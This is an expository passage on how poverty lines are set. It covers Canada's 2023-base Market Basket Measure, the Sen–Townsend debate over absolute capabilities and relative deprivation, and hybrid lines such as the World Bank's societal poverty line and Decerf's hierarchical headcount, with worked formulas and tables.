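The Minimum Income Standard isn't an official poverty line, and its researchers don't claim that it measures poverty. Canada, however, has used a needs budget, the Market Basket Measure, as its official poverty line since 2018, and the law requires the government to review the measure regularly.

The basket covers food, clothing, shelter, transport and other expenses for a couple with a girl of nine and a boy of thirteen. Much of it is based on expert standards. The food, for example, follows a health department diet, and the shelter is a three-bedroom home that needs no major repairs. For "other expenses", the statisticians multiply the cost of food and clothing by a fixed factor, similar to Orshansky's multiplier. They price the basket separately for each region and adjust it for families of other sizes.

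The latest revision is in Statistics Canada's *The proposed methodology for the 2023-base Market Basket Measure of poverty* (2025). It updated the housing and spending data, added prices from shop scanners and websites, and created a separate item for a landline, mobile phones and internet access, based on the telecommunications regulator's minimum service standard. The new basket cost about 2 percent more on average. For the reference family, the line rose from $57,531 to $60,864 in Toronto and fell from $54,247 to $50,062 in rural Alberta.

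In 2023, 10.2 percent of Canadians were poor under the old basket and 10.9 percent under the new one, a difference of 269,000 people. Switching baskets raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points in Ontario but lowered it by 1.4 in Nova Scotia. The previous update, in 2018, replaced a ten-year-old basket and added 2.3 points to the poverty rate.

Statistics Canada expects that holding reviews every five years will prevent such large jumps. But several smaller increases can add up to the same rise, and they attract less attention.

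The redrawing made little difference to the recent trend. When it finalized the new measure, Statistics Canada (2025) reported that poverty rose from 6.4 percent in 2020 to 10.2 percent in 2023 on the old basket, and from 6.8 to 10.9 percent on the new one. The rise is about four points on either basket, and it came from the end of pandemic benefits and from higher living costs. Smaller changes need more care. *Stubbornly high*, from the Canadian anti-poverty foundation Maytree, gives 11.1 percent for 2023 and 11 percent for 2024. Comparing its 2024 figure with Statistics Canada's 10.9 percent for 2023 would suggest a small rise, although Maytree's own figures show almost no change.

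### Comparable budgets across Europe

The British and Canadian budgets each cover one country. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have tried to price basic needs across the whole European Union, in a project on measuring and monitoring absolute poverty called ABSPO. They start from the cost of food and apply the same procedure in every member state. National poverty lines in developing countries lack this consistency because statistical offices choose different nutrient targets, reference households and ways of adjusting for regional prices.

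In the test described earlier, Moatsos replaced these budgets with a single line, which cut the count of poor people by 82 percent in Finland and raised it by 56 percent in Romania. The India Forum adds that the average country's count changed by slightly more than a million people and that only three countries kept their place in the ranking.

Finland's count fell sharply because its own budget is well above the common line of $21.82 a day, even after PPP conversion. Allen's figures suggest one reason is that heating and rent make the same level of subsistence more expensive in a cold, rich country. Finland's budget may also allow for more than subsistence. If the allowance for non-food goods follows what households in each country spend, then Finns get a more generous standard than Romanians, and part of the gap that Moatsos found reflects Finnish spending habits rather than the cost of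 subsistence.

### Custom and need

The same suspicion applies to every needs budget. Critics say that experts and panels take whatever the people around them have and call it a need. Plenty of evidence supports this. One woman in a British group supported including the streaming subscription because she had felt left out when everyone was talking about a series she hadn't seen. The beer and tobacco in Rowntree's budget also reflected custom.

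Custom also influences Allen's method, though it seems better protected. He chose among the four diets partly by asking which one resembled the food of the poor, and he openly writes that their choices "imply the poverty line". His nutrient targets aren't purely biological either. He adopted the official recommendation of 21 milligrams of niacin a day, whereas pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, becomes widespread when men get less than 7. His three square metres of housing come from places where poor people had no choice but to live that close together, so custom lowers the line here, whereas critics usually worry that it raises it.

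Allen replies that some arbitrariness is unavoidable, and that an explicit budget "makes the decisions visible, so they can be debated". This is a good reply where the list is explicit, because a critic can cross out an item and see how the line changes, which isn't possible with a line set at 60 percent of median income. The streaming subscription costs £5.99 a month, or 0.3 percent of the single adult's budget. The £200 a year for healthcare is 0.8 percent, and the rent is 28 percent. The objection to streaming may be correct, but it hardly affects the line, so a critic who thinks the standard is too high would do better to argue about housing.

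The reply fails for the parts nobody has itemised, such as Canada's "other expenses" or the non-food allowance in the cost-of-basic-needs method. In the example at the start of this section, that allowance was 30 out of 130 or 60 out of 160. Making the choices visible also doesn't settle who should make them, and the World Bank refused to adopt a needs-based indicator for that reason.

Some budget changes that look like changes in custom are responses to worse circumstances. British parents added a car in 2012 partly because they thought bus services had deteriorated, and the healthcare money was added because people were waiting so long for public treatment. A household whose bus stops running is worse off even if its income and all prices stay the same. Neither a fixed nor a relative line would register the loss. The groups noticed it because they were asked how somebody would get to work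 or see a physiotherapist.

They can also come to expect less. Families in 2008 wanted regular modest meals out, and by 2018 they were content with four a year. During a long decline, groups could gradually shorten the list, each finding the current version reasonable.

The safeguard is to keep the old list and price it alongside the new one, as Rowntree did in 1936 and Statistics Canada did for 2023. The old list then shows how poverty has changed by the earlier standard, and the gap between the two rates shows the effect of redrawing the list. This comparison is possible only for years in which someone has calculated both rates. Canada aims to halve poverty from its 2015 level by 2030, but Statistics Canada has carried the new basket back only to 2020. Unless it extends the new series back to 2015 or continues the old one through 2030, the final assessment of that target will rest on two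 different baskets.

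## What should stay constant: goods, capabilities or standing

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith remarked that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of Europe by his time a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. If someone had set a poverty line for eighteenth-century London by pricing a Roman list of necessities, they would have kept the goods constant, as Rowntree did when he applied his 1899 list to York in 1936. But a labourer who could afford only the goods on the Roman list would have had no linen shirt, and so would have been ashamed to appear in public.

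So a line can keep the goods the same and still fail to preserve something the goods were for. A relative line keeps a person's standing the same, measured as the ratio of their income to the typical income. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) that a poverty standard should instead hold constant what people are able to do. Townsend rejected this in 1985, defending his theory of relative deprivation, and Sen replied in the same issue of the journal. Hick's *Poverty as Capability Deprivation* (2014) calls the debate ill-tempered and notes that both men later found it less than illuminating. Although they talked past each other, their underlying disagreement matters for deciding when a line should move.

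### From a bicycle to a poverty line

Sen uses the example of a bicycle, a good that has the characteristic of providing transport. It gives its owner the ability to get around, which Sen calls a capability, and that ability may bring pleasure. He thinks capabilities come closer to a standard of living than goods, their characteristics or pleasure do. Owning a bicycle doesn't help someone get around if a disability prevents them from riding it. Pleasure is also a poor measure, because a contented peasant may be happier than a grumbling rich man without having a higher standard of living.

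His argument about poverty then runs roughly as follows:

1. People are poor if they can't reach a minimum level of certain basic capabilities, such as being well fed, getting an education or appearing in public without shame.
2. Whether someone falls short of that minimum doesn't depend on how many others fall short of it.
3. For some of these capabilities, the goods a person needs depend on what other people own.
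4. When other people get richer, the same capability can therefore require more goods, and so more income.
5. So a standard fixed in capabilities can require a poverty line that rises in real terms.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which Sen supports with examples besides the shirt. Where most families own cars, bus services may be poor, so a family without a car has more trouble getting around than it would in a poorer country. Where most households own refrigerators, shops may sell food in ways that make life difficult without one. Neither example depends on anyone feeling ashamed. But the premise doesn't hold for every capability, since the food a person needs to be well nourished changes much less with the neighbours' incomes.

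Suppose that adequate food costs 6,000 a year whatever other people earn, and that taking part in community life costs 30 percent of the median income. With a median of 20,000, a person needs 12,000 for both. If the median rises to 30,000, the same two capabilities cost 15,000. The poverty line has risen by 25 percent and the median by 50 percent, an income elasticity of 0.5. A standard that stays constant in capabilities can therefore produce a line between a fixed one and a relative one.

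This kind of increase doesn't clearly fit any one of the three reasons for changing a line's number. Prices and data haven't changed, so the standard has changed if it is defined by goods, but if it is defined by capabilities, only the cost of meeting it has risen.

### Having less, and failing because of it

Mack and Lansley (1985), in *Poor Britain*, quote a benefit claimant who said "my kids don't get what other kids get". This could mean the children have less than others, which is true of many children who aren't poor. It could also mean they can't do some things at all because other families have more. Sen thinks much of the argument about relative poverty confuses the two.

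A pupil who scores 70 in a test when the rest of the class scores 90 has achieved less than her classmates, but if 50 is enough to follow next year's course, she hasn't failed at anything. If the teacher then speeds up to suit the others, and following the course takes 80, she can no longer follow it. Her position in the class caused this failure, but the failure is absolute, and it would be no smaller if five other pupils couldn't follow the course either. Sen's own example is an uncrowded beach. A person can enjoy it only if they know about it and most people don't, but they want an empty beach, not the satisfaction of knowing more than others.

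This also affects how economists should add up poverty. Many of them accept that a transfer of money from a richer person to a poorer one must reduce inequality. Sen doubts that it must always reduce poverty. His own measure is

*P* = *H*[*I* + (1 − *I*)*G*]

where *H* is the poverty rate, *I* is the average shortfall of the poor as a share of the line, and *G* is the Gini coefficient among the poor. Divide a population into five equal groups, with a poverty line of 12. One group has incomes of 4, another has 12.5, and the rest have more. Only the first group is poor, and *P* is 0.13. If everyone on 12.5 now gives 1 to someone on 4, incomes become more equal, but two groups are below the line and *P* rises to 0.18. On a purely relative view, that result would be a defect in the measure. If people below the line can't take part in the life of their community, and people just above it can,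 then pushing a fifth of the population below it is a real loss, and the measure should be able to register it.

### Townsend's reply

Townsend defined people as poor when they lack the resources for the diet, activities and living conditions customary in their society. He added that their resources are so far below the average that they are in effect shut out of ordinary life. He thought physical needs could not be separated from social ones. Hick cites Townsend's example of a cup of tea, which has no nutritional value but helps maintain relationships when people offer it to visitors.

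Townsend (1985) responded to Sen in *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty*. According to dos Santos (2017), in *Poverty as Lack of Capabilities*, Townsend said that Sen's capabilities gave only "confused grounds" for keeping an absolute core. He insisted that needs of every type, and even capabilities, "are socially created". He found Sen's emphasis on starvation "wholly unacceptable" because Sen gave no scientific criteria for identifying or ranking needs. He also thought this emphasis was politically dangerous, because a government that accepted hunger as the core of poverty might feel entitled to provide only subsistence rations.

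Sen replied in *A Sociological Approach to the Measurement of Poverty* (1985), denying most of the views that Townsend had attributed to him. As dos Santos reports, Sen wrote that an absolute standard can change over time, differ between societies and cover more than food. It is absolute because it judges people against a minimum level instead of against the levels that others enjoy. By that standard, a hungry person is poor even if everyone else is hungry too.

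Sen has the stronger argument on the main point. Townsend is right that the need for a linen shirt has a social origin, but a person can still meet or fail to meet such a need. Toru Yamamori, an economist at Doshisha University, treats the dispute as a misunderstanding between two thinkers who both drew on Smith.

Townsend's point about ranking needs is harder to dismiss. He observed that people in every society sometimes put other drives ahead of satisfying hunger. Bao and Liao (2022) collect supporting evidence in *Capability Approach*. In two villages in Karnataka, India, families spent nearly seven years' income on a daughter's wedding and dowry, and 15 percent of their total spending went on village festivals. South African families typically spent 40 percent of a year's income on an adult's funeral, then ate less afterwards. Bao and Liao conclude that an absolute core gives too little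 weight to preferences and social norms.

Sen can answer this, because capabilities concern what a person could do, not what they end up doing. Someone who fasts for religious reasons but could eat is not deprived of food. A family that can pay for either enough food or a decent funeral, but not both, is poor whichever it chooses, and a researcher can see this without ranking the two needs. A government that has to decide which need to help with first does have to rank them, so Townsend's demand for criteria still applies to that decision.

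In defending an absolute standard, Sen conceded that the list of minimum capabilities varies between societies and reflects the standards of the time. A poverty line can then rise because a shirt has become necessary for avoiding shame, or because society has added a capability to the list. The standard is "absolute" in his sense in both cases, but the required capabilities stay constant only in the first. Comparing two dates therefore means fixing the list, which Sen's definition doesn't require.

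### A famine, a luxury car and a school lesson

In the winter of 1944–45, famine spread across much of the Dutch population. A relative poverty rate doesn't change when everyone's income falls by the same proportion, and Sen considered this a decisive objection to a purely relative view. Townsend had suggested that, for want of a better criterion, the standard should follow the average rise or fall in real incomes. That rule would have lowered the poverty line while people starved. His full definition does somewhat better, because a starving family can't get its customary diet, if "customary" refers to what people ate before the famine. But the part of the definition that compares a family's resources with the average fails, because the average has collapsed too.

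A standard fixed in capabilities still counts hungry people as poor in the famine, because nobody needs less food when the neighbours are hungry too. Sen adds that social requirements don't drop at once either. In the invented example above, if participation always cost 30 percent of the current median, a fall in the median from 20,000 to 16,000 would lower the cost of the two capabilities to 10,800. In practice, employers and neighbours would expect much the same clothes for some time, and the line should stay near 12,000 until those expectations changed.

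Sen then imagines a society where some people can buy only one Cadillac a day while others can buy two, and he calls it absurd to describe the first group as poor. The European poverty line would still count them as poor if they had half the median income. A much milder version occurs in real statistics. Hick reports that relative poverty in 2005 was 19 percent in Britain and 14 percent in Bulgaria, although the British line had more than four times the purchasing power of the Bulgarian one. He argues that this result follows from Townsend's concept of poverty, so better measurement wouldn't remove it.

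The luxury-car case is awkward for Sen too. If people who buy only one car a day are too ashamed to be seen in public, they lack a capability that he counts as basic, and so they are poor. Mark Peacock calls such people the "affluent poor" and argues that Sen's approach logically allows for them. Smith's original wording excludes most of them, because he counted as necessities only the things that custom makes it indecent for respectable people of even the lowest rank to go without. Dunn (2021), in *Necessities Laid Bare*, points out that this left out tea, sugar and ale. Smith was asking about the least that a respectable person could get by with, which is usually far below what the typical person owns. Any of the affluent poor who still lack something Smith would count have the money for every other capability, so it seems better to say that they lack one capability than to call them poor.

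Sen and Townsend come closest to agreeing on the case of a schoolchild without a television. Sen took the example from an unpublished paper by Theo Cooper, who suggested that a child in Western Europe or North America might not be able to follow the school programme without one. Today's equivalent would be a laptop. Townsend would say that society has created a new need. In Sen's view, the British child has the same need as a child in Tanzania, to get an education, but requires more goods to meet it. Both would count the child who lacks those goods as deprived.

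The relative and capability standards give different results if a pupil's classmates also lack the device needed to follow lessons. In a poor district, for example, there may be no family that owns the device, even though the national curriculum assumes that every pupil has one. A comparison within the class would show no deprivation, although none of the children can follow the lessons. Townsend could reply that the right comparison is with the whole country, but then the result depends on which group the researcher picks. The capability standard only requires someone to check whether the children can follow. It also registers an improvement if the school lends every pupil a device, which no income line would do.

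Schooling raises a different difficulty because, as Bao and Liao argue, education is partly a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much of it others have. If employers hire from the top of a queue ranked by qualifications, a certificate is worth less as more people get one. The share of Indian children who completed primary school rose from 71.5 percent in 1995 to 94.6 percent in 2020, so five years of schooling probably counts for less with employers than it did. Bao and Liao see this as a reason to measure education in relative terms. But if the capability is being able to get a decent job, schooling is one of the means to it, and Sen's argument already allows the amount of schooling required to rise. His approach has difficulty only where people want to be ahead of others, because growth cannot give that to everyone.

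### How far needs rise with income

In his reply to Sen, Townsend claimed that society "manufactures" needs as it grows, and surveys can test this. Dunn takes him to imply that new needs cancel out any gain in income that everyone shares. Wilhelm Schulz, a German writer whom Karl Marx quoted, gave an early version of the idea in 1843. He wrote that if output per head rises by a third while a worker's pay stays the same, the worker has become a third poorer. (By his own reasoning it should be a quarter.) Smith believed nearly the opposite, that growth improves the lives of the poorest even if their share of income doesn't change, so Dunn thinks Townsend was wrong to claim Smith as a forerunner.

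Dunn tested the claim against surveys in which people chose necessities from a list. Majorities in Benin, Gabon, Liberia and Mali chose electricity, a radio and being able to buy a television. Average income per head ranged from about $1,300 in Liberia to $14,200 in Gabon, compared with $42,400 in Britain in 2012. If needs rose in proportion to income, the lists in the poorer countries should have been far more basic. The surveys don't price the items, and a television in Mali may be a much cheaper one than in Britain, so the results can't be used to calculate an elasticity. But they suggest that needs rise more slowly than incomes, as Fisher found for older American poverty lines.

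### Who draws up the list

Sen never published a list of basic capabilities, but *A Philosophical Review of Poverty* (Wolff, Lamb and Zur-Szpiro, 2015) notes that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum did. The economist Meghnad Desai proposed a list of five and a method for measuring them. The choice of list can matter more than any other part of the design. A list that contains only nutrition, shelter and freedom from disease produces something close to a fixed line, while adding the ability to take part in the life of the community makes the line rise with incomes.

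Sen says that the conventions of a society are facts for the researcher to discover. This works for the shirt, since anyone could have found out how Londoners treated a labourer without one. It helps less in deciding whether avoiding shame belongs on the list, which is a judgement about what matters. For that, Yamamori notes, Sen relies on public reasoning, meaning open discussion in which people have to defend their claims to others. Mack and Lansley instead counted an item as a necessity if most survey respondents said it was one, and counted people as deprived only if they went without because they couldn't afford it. This settles who decides and separates poverty from taste, but it produces a list of goods, and respondents don't have to say what each one is for.

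### From a capability to a sum of money

Even with an agreed list, someone has to work out the income needed to reach each item, and that income differs from person to person. Sen points out that an older or disabled person may need less food than a young worker but much more money to get around. In his account of India, people in Kerala ate the fewest calories in the country and lived the longest, partly because they were smaller than people elsewhere, such as Punjabis, and had better medical services. He suggested adjusting each person's income for how well they can turn it into capabilities, but left the method to future research.

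Townsend had already tried something similar. He scored households on the customary things they went without and compared the scores with their incomes. He expected to find an income below which people suddenly withdrew from ordinary social life, and thought he had found it at about 150 percent of Supplementary Benefit, the means-tested benefit of the time, though he admitted that the evidence was only suggestive. Sen thought Townsend was in effect estimating what it costs to meet an absolute need, so this may be the most practical method either of them offered. But the exercise has to be repeated as society changes. If officials instead kept the line at 150 percent of the benefit, a government could reduce measured poverty by cutting the benefit, an absurdity Sen had criticised in other British studies.

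What a person can do also depends on more than income. Someone may stay at home because they are ill, the buses have stopped or they are afraid of crime, and more money may not help. Wolff and colleagues conclude that poverty defined as a lack of capabilities would be "very hard to measure". For practical and political reasons, they recommend keeping the traditional definition based on income and wealth, while accepting that people above the line may be badly deprived in other ways. This seems sensible for a headline statistic, but the income line still needs to be checked against what people can do, or nobody will notice when the same income stops being enough.

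### Needing less, or getting used to less

People who have gone without for a long time may stop asking for much, so asking them what they need may understate it. Sen had rejected happiness as a measure for a similar reason, and Yamamori notes that both Sen and Townsend accepted that people may fail to see their own unmet needs. Townsend went further, writing that the public had a "severely limited conception of need", and wanted detached scientific observation instead. Mack and Lansley objected that using a concept of need outside people's own feelings and experience could teach us a lot about inequality but nothing about poverty.

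British surveys of what people consider necessities can't show on their own whether people came to need less or got used to having less. Researchers ran them in 1983, 1990, 1999 and 2012, and real median disposable income rose by 77 percent between the first and the last. Yet Dunn finds only one item, the telephone, that a majority called a necessity in 2012 after rejecting it in an earlier survey. He counts 14 occasions on which an item that fell short in 2012 had previously won a majority. The researchers attributed the lost support to "reduced public expectations" in harder economic times. Dunn objects that median income in 2011–12 was still 11 percent higher than in 1998–99, around the time of the previous survey. But it had barely changed in ten years, and people's expectations may depend more on the recent trend than on the level.

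Asking what each item was for would help. If people stop calling a landline a necessity because they all have mobile phones, they can still call a doctor or an employer, so the requirement has changed. If they stop mentioning an evening out with friends, and now see their friends less, they have lost a capability and stopped expecting it. To tell the two apart, researchers need a record of what people could do earlier, because a record of what they owned or asked for would look the same in both cases.

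Avoiding shame is the hardest capability to check in this way, because it depends on attitudes. If Smith's labourer stops minding that he has no linen shirt, he may have grown used to contempt, or linen may have gone out of fashion. He could feel the same in either case, so we have to look at how other people treat him. If employers still turn him away and neighbours still avoid him for lacking the shirt, he still needs it.

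## Lines that combine a fixed floor with a moving part

Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt also shows a weakness in relative lines. A line at 60 percent of the median implies that the cost of taking part in society falls in proportion to the median, approaching zero as the society gets poorer. Ravallion and Chen, in *Weakly Relative Poverty*, find this implausible, because a respectable shirt presumably cost a poor labourer as much as it cost anyone else.

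"Weakly Relative Poverty" (Ravallion and Chen, 2011) proposes that any measure of poverty must fall if all incomes rise in the same proportion, and rise if they all fall in the same proportion. A relative line doesn't meet this condition because the poverty rate stays the same in both cases. A fixed line meets it, but doesn't rise with the cost of a respectable appearance. A hybrid line can rise with the median and still meet the condition, as long as its income elasticity stays below 1.

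### A constant elasticity

The economist James Foster proposed a simple hybrid in 1998. If *f* is a fixed line and *r* is a relative one, the hybrid line is

*z* = *r*^ρ × *f*^(1 − ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1

When the median rises by 1 percent, *r* rises by 1 percent and *f* does not change, so *z* rises by ρ percent. The elasticity is therefore ρ at every level of income. In the five-household example, with ρ at 0.5, a rise in the median from 20 to 30 moves the relative line from 12 to 18 and the hybrid line from 12 to √(18 × 12), about 14.7. According to Decerf, Foster hoped that people would discuss how relative a line should be instead of arguing about whether it should be relative. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* leaves the choice of ρ to political debate.

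Some evidence supports an elasticity near one half. Ravallion (2019), in *On Measuring Global Poverty*, compared 598 national lines with average living standards, allowing for lasting differences between countries, and found an average elasticity of 0.52. But when he compared countries with one another, the elasticity rose from 0.36 in the poorest to nearly 1 in rich ones, which Foster's formula can't reproduce. Foster's line also has no minimum, so it keeps falling as a country gets poorer.

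### The larger of two thresholds

Anthony Atkinson, who later chaired the World Bank's commission on global poverty, and the French economist François Bourguignon added a minimum in 2001. They started from two capabilities, physical survival and social inclusion, and gave each its own threshold. A person has to clear both to escape poverty, so the line is the larger of the two:

*z* = max(*f*, *k* × *m*)

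Here *m* is average consumption. Atkinson and Bourguignon set the floor *f* at the World Bank's dollar a day and chose 0.37 for *k* after looking at how national lines varied with consumption. The floor therefore applied in countries where people consumed less than about $2.70 a day on average, and the relative threshold applied elsewhere.

A relative line needs a floor because it can fall below the cost of survival in the poorest countries. Ravallion notes that a line at half of mean income would average $0.64 a day in the 15 poorest countries, in 2005 prices. One estimate of the cost of bare survival is $0.67. In the poorest country the line would be $0.38, which is probably too little to survive on for long.

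But above the floor, this is an ordinary relative line with an elasticity of 1, so it doesn't meet Ravallion and Chen's condition. It implies that evenly shared growth in a country like China does not reduce poverty. Ravallion and Chen call this very hard to accept, "not least, we would conjecture, in China".

### Adding a constant

Their own line, published in 2011, differs by one term:

*z* = max(floor, *a* + *k* × *m*), with *a* greater than 0

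The constant *a* is the minimum cost of social inclusion, however poor the society. The hypothetical budget in the previous section, 6,000 for food plus 30 percent of the median for community life, had the same form apart from the floor.

To see that the moving part meets the condition, multiply every income by a number *g* greater than 1. Someone who started with income *y* is now poor if *gy* < *a* + *kgm*. Dividing by *g* gives

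*y* < *a*/*g* + *km*

Before the growth, the cut-off was *a* + *km*. Since *a*/*g* is smaller than *a*, people who were just below the line are now above it, and nobody has fallen below it. If *a* were zero, *g* would cancel, as it does for a relative line.

The elasticity above the floor follows from the definition. The line rises by *k* for each unit of *m*, so

elasticity = *k* × *m*/*z* = *km*/(*a* + *km*) = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *km*)

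As *m* grows, the last fraction shrinks towards zero and the elasticity approaches 1 without reaching it. At an elasticity of 0.9, for example, if all incomes grow by 1 percent, the line rises by 0.9 percent and poor people gain only about 0.1 percent relative to it. The same growth therefore reduces measured poverty less and less as a country gets richer.

### The World Bank's societal poverty line

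The World Bank adopted a line of this kind in 2018, on the advice of Atkinson's commission, and called it the societal poverty line. It uses the median instead of the mean. In 2017 prices, the World Bank gives the formula as

max($2.15, $1.15 + 0.5 × median)

The floor is the World Bank's international poverty line, which has since risen to $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. The table applies the 2017-price formula to three medians.

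| Median per day | $1.15 plus half the median | Societal line | Elasticity | Line as a share of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $1.90 | $2.15 | 0 | 143% |
| $5.00 | $3.65 | $3.65 | 0.68 | 73% |
| $40.00 | $21.15 | $21.15 | 0.95 | 53% |

The moving part sets the line once the median rises above $2.00. In the first country the line is above the median, so more than half the population is poor. In the third country the line is nearly a relative one.

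In Ravallion's 2019 estimates, a similar line changed measured global poverty. Its floor was $1.90 a day in 2011 prices, and its moving part followed mean income, reduced for inequality.

| | Below the floor | Above the floor, below the moving part | All below the hybrid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.85 billion (35%) | 0.7 billion (13%) | 2.55 billion (48%) |
| 2013 | 0.77 billion (11%) | 1.5 billion (21%) | 2.3 billion (32%) |

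Extreme poverty fell by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and poverty measured by the hybrid line fell by about 0.7. Ravallion calculates that just under 80 percent of the people who rose above the floor were still below their own country's line.

The contrast was starker in Ravallion and Chen's earlier figures for developing countries from 1981 to 2005. The number of people below $1.25 a day fell from 1.9 to 1.4 billion, while the number below the hybrid line rose from 2.3 to 2.6 billion. The share of the population below the hybrid line fell from 63 to 47 percent. In South Asia, however, that share rose slightly, from 62 to 63 percent, while the share below $1.25 fell from 59 to 40 percent. People there could buy more than before, but the hybrid line had risen from $1.29 to $1.69 a day.

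Progress on the floor itself has since slowed. Ravallion noted that the trend up to 2013 would have ended extreme poverty by 2025, but he thought this very unlikely. According to the United Nations, the poverty rate at the higher $3.00 line is only three percentage points lower in 2026 than in 2015.

### Where the parameters come from

Economists get numbers such as the societal line's $1.15 and 0.5 by fitting them to the poverty lines that governments already use, not by working out what social inclusion costs. Ravallion and Chen plotted developing countries' poverty lines against average consumption. The lines barely rose until consumption reached about $2 a day, then rose by about $1 for every extra $3 of consumption. Ravallion and Chen chose a floor of $1.25, a constant of $0.60 and a slope of one third. A statistical search for the best-fitting bend gave nearly the same floor and slope.

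They argue that national lines are good evidence because a country would not keep a line that seemed far too mean or too generous. The flat part also has separate support. Ravallion and Michael Lokshin found in Malawi that very poor people gained more from having better-off friends and neighbours than they lost by comparing themselves with them. For people with higher incomes, the loss was larger than the gain.

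A close fit shows what governments do, which may not be what people need. A richer country's line may be higher because the same capabilities cost more there, or because its government has adopted a more generous standard, and we can't tell which from the lines alone. Ravallion therefore suggests treating the poverty rates under the fixed and hybrid lines as lower and upper bounds on the true rate. In 2013 that range was wide, from 11 to 32 percent of the world's population.

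The calibration also uses differences between countries to predict change over time. China, however, left its line unchanged in real terms for more than twenty years while average income quadrupled. Ravallion and Chen plausibly attribute such delays partly to political resistance, but that explanation weakens the claim that national lines reflect what people currently mean by poverty. The elasticity of 0.52 is better evidence of how lines change over time because it is based on changes within countries. The fit is partly circular for rich countries because the data behind Ravallion's 2019 version include European countries, many of which set their line at 60 percent of the median following a committee's choice of that figure.

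### The American supplemental measure

The United States developed a hybrid line without a formula of this kind. In 1995 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government, proposed tying the poverty line to what families spend on food, clothing and shelter. The Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure grew out of that proposal. In the version Ravallion described in 2019, the bureau ranked households by spending on these items and utilities, took the amount at the 33rd percentile, and multiplied it by 1.2 to allow for other needs.

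Because people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer, Ravallion and Chen expected the panel's line to rise more slowly than income, with an elasticity that varies between 0 and 1. The line has no floor, so it can fall if families cut back on rent and food.

Child Trends (2023), an American research organisation, lists three supplemental thresholds for a couple with two children in 2021: $31,453 for renters, $31,107 for owners with a mortgage and $26,279 for owners without one. The official threshold was $27,479. Yet 5.2 percent of children were poor on the supplemental measure, compared with 15.3 percent on the official one. The higher thresholds for renters and mortgage holders would raise the poverty rate, so most of the gap has to come from the supplemental measure's broader definition of income.

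To see how the moving threshold affects the trend, researchers have to change only the line and keep the definition of income constant. Christopher Wimer and colleagues did this with an anchored series, which applies one recent year's supplemental threshold to all earlier years. If real spending on necessities has grown, the ordinary threshold was lower than the anchored one in the past. The anchored series then counts more people as poor in the early years and shows a larger fall in poverty, even though the two series agree in the anchor year.

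Ravallion doubts that comparisons with other people should apply only to basic goods, since someone may feel just as left out for lack of a less essential one, such as the streaming subscription the British woman wanted. His criticism is fair if the measure is meant to capture exclusion, but weaker if it is meant to keep up with the rising cost of a basic home and diet.

The Century Foundation, an American think tank, wants the government to drop the official poverty measure and publish a line at half of median disposable income alongside an improved supplemental measure. The two resulting poverty rates might move in opposite directions.

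### Giving priority to people below the floor

A hybrid line avoids such disagreements by producing a single count, but the count doesn't separate people below the minimum for subsistence from others below the line. In a country with a median of $5 a day, the societal line is $3.65. Someone living on $1 counts the same as someone living on $3.60, though only the first is below the subsistence minimum.

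Measures that account for distance from the line can give even stranger results. A woman on $2.00 in the country with the $1.50 median is 7 percent short of her line, and a man on $10 in the country with the $40 median is 53 percent short of his. A poverty gap measure therefore counts the man on $10 as more than seven times as poor as the woman on $2.

Decerf (2020), in *Combining absolute and relative poverty*, proposes a family of measures that rule this out. Anyone below the floor counts as poorer than anyone who is only below the moving part, whichever countries they live in. The simplest version, which he developed with colleagues, is the hierarchical headcount:

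*HH* = *H*ₐ + ω*H*ᵣ, where ω = (*z* − *ȳ*)/(*z* − *f*)

*H*ₐ is the share of people below the floor *f*, *H*ᵣ is the share between the floor and the hybrid line *z*, and *ȳ* is the average income of that second group. People below the floor count in full. The others count for less the closer they are to the hybrid line. With a floor of $2.15, a line of $3.65 and an average income of $3.05 in the second group, ω is 0.60/1.50, or 0.4. Suppose that half of those below the floor now rise above it, but not above the hybrid line, and that ω stays the same:

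| | Below the floor | Only below the moving part | Ordinary rate | Hierarchical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| After | 10% | 20% | 30% | 18% |

The weight falls gradually from 1 at the floor to 0 at the line, so a small error in placing the floor doesn't abruptly change how much someone counts. Everyone below the floor has the same weight, though, whether they live on $2.10 or $1. Other measures in the family give more weight to the poorest, but they are more sensitive to errors in recording their incomes.

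Decerf and Ferrando prove in *Unambiguous trends combining absolute and relative income poverty* that in some cases the weights don't affect the direction of the trend. In Ravallion's global figures, for example, the rate would have fallen from 35 percent in 1990 to 32 percent in 2013 even if the second group had counted for nothing in 1990 and in full in 2013. Decerf and Ferrando also surveyed people in the United States, Britain and South Africa, and Decerf reports broad support for treating those below the floor as poorer.

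He also argues that one combined measure is better than two separate ones, because an absolute rate and a relative rate can disagree even when everyone is better off, counting both their own income and their relative position. That is true, but a statistician can't recognise such a case without knowing how much relative position matters to people, and national poverty lines don't settle that. Publishing *H*ₐ and *H*ᵣ next to the combined figure would let readers apply their own weights and show governments which of the two groups is growing.

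### When the median falls

A floor stops the hybrid line from falling only where the median is already low. If every income drops by 20 percent, the three countries in the earlier table change as follows:

| Median | Societal line | Change in the line | Incomes before the slump that are newly below the line | The same, had the line stayed put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 → $1.20 | $2.15 → $2.15 | None | $2.15 to $2.69 | $2.15 to $2.69 |
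| $5 → $4 | $3.65 → $3.15 | −14% | $3.65 to $3.94 | $3.65 to $4.56 |
| $40 → $32 | $21.15 → $17.15 | −19% | $21.15 to $21.44 | $21.15 to $26.44 |

When everyone in the richest country loses a fifth of their income, measured poverty rises only if someone's income was less than 29 cents a day above the line. Any rise satisfies Ravallion and Chen's condition, which sets no minimum. The Greek slump would have looked much the same on this line as on the European one, because $1.15 a day is a small part of any western European country's line.

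Latin America in the 1980s is a real example. In Ravallion and Chen's figures, the region's average hybrid line fell from $4.63 in 1981 to $3.93 in 1990, and the share of people below the hybrid lines fell from 52.5 to 43.3 percent. The share below $1.25 rose at first but ended the decade slightly lower, so the falling line may not explain all of the improvement. But some people may have left poverty only because the average line dropped by 15 percent.

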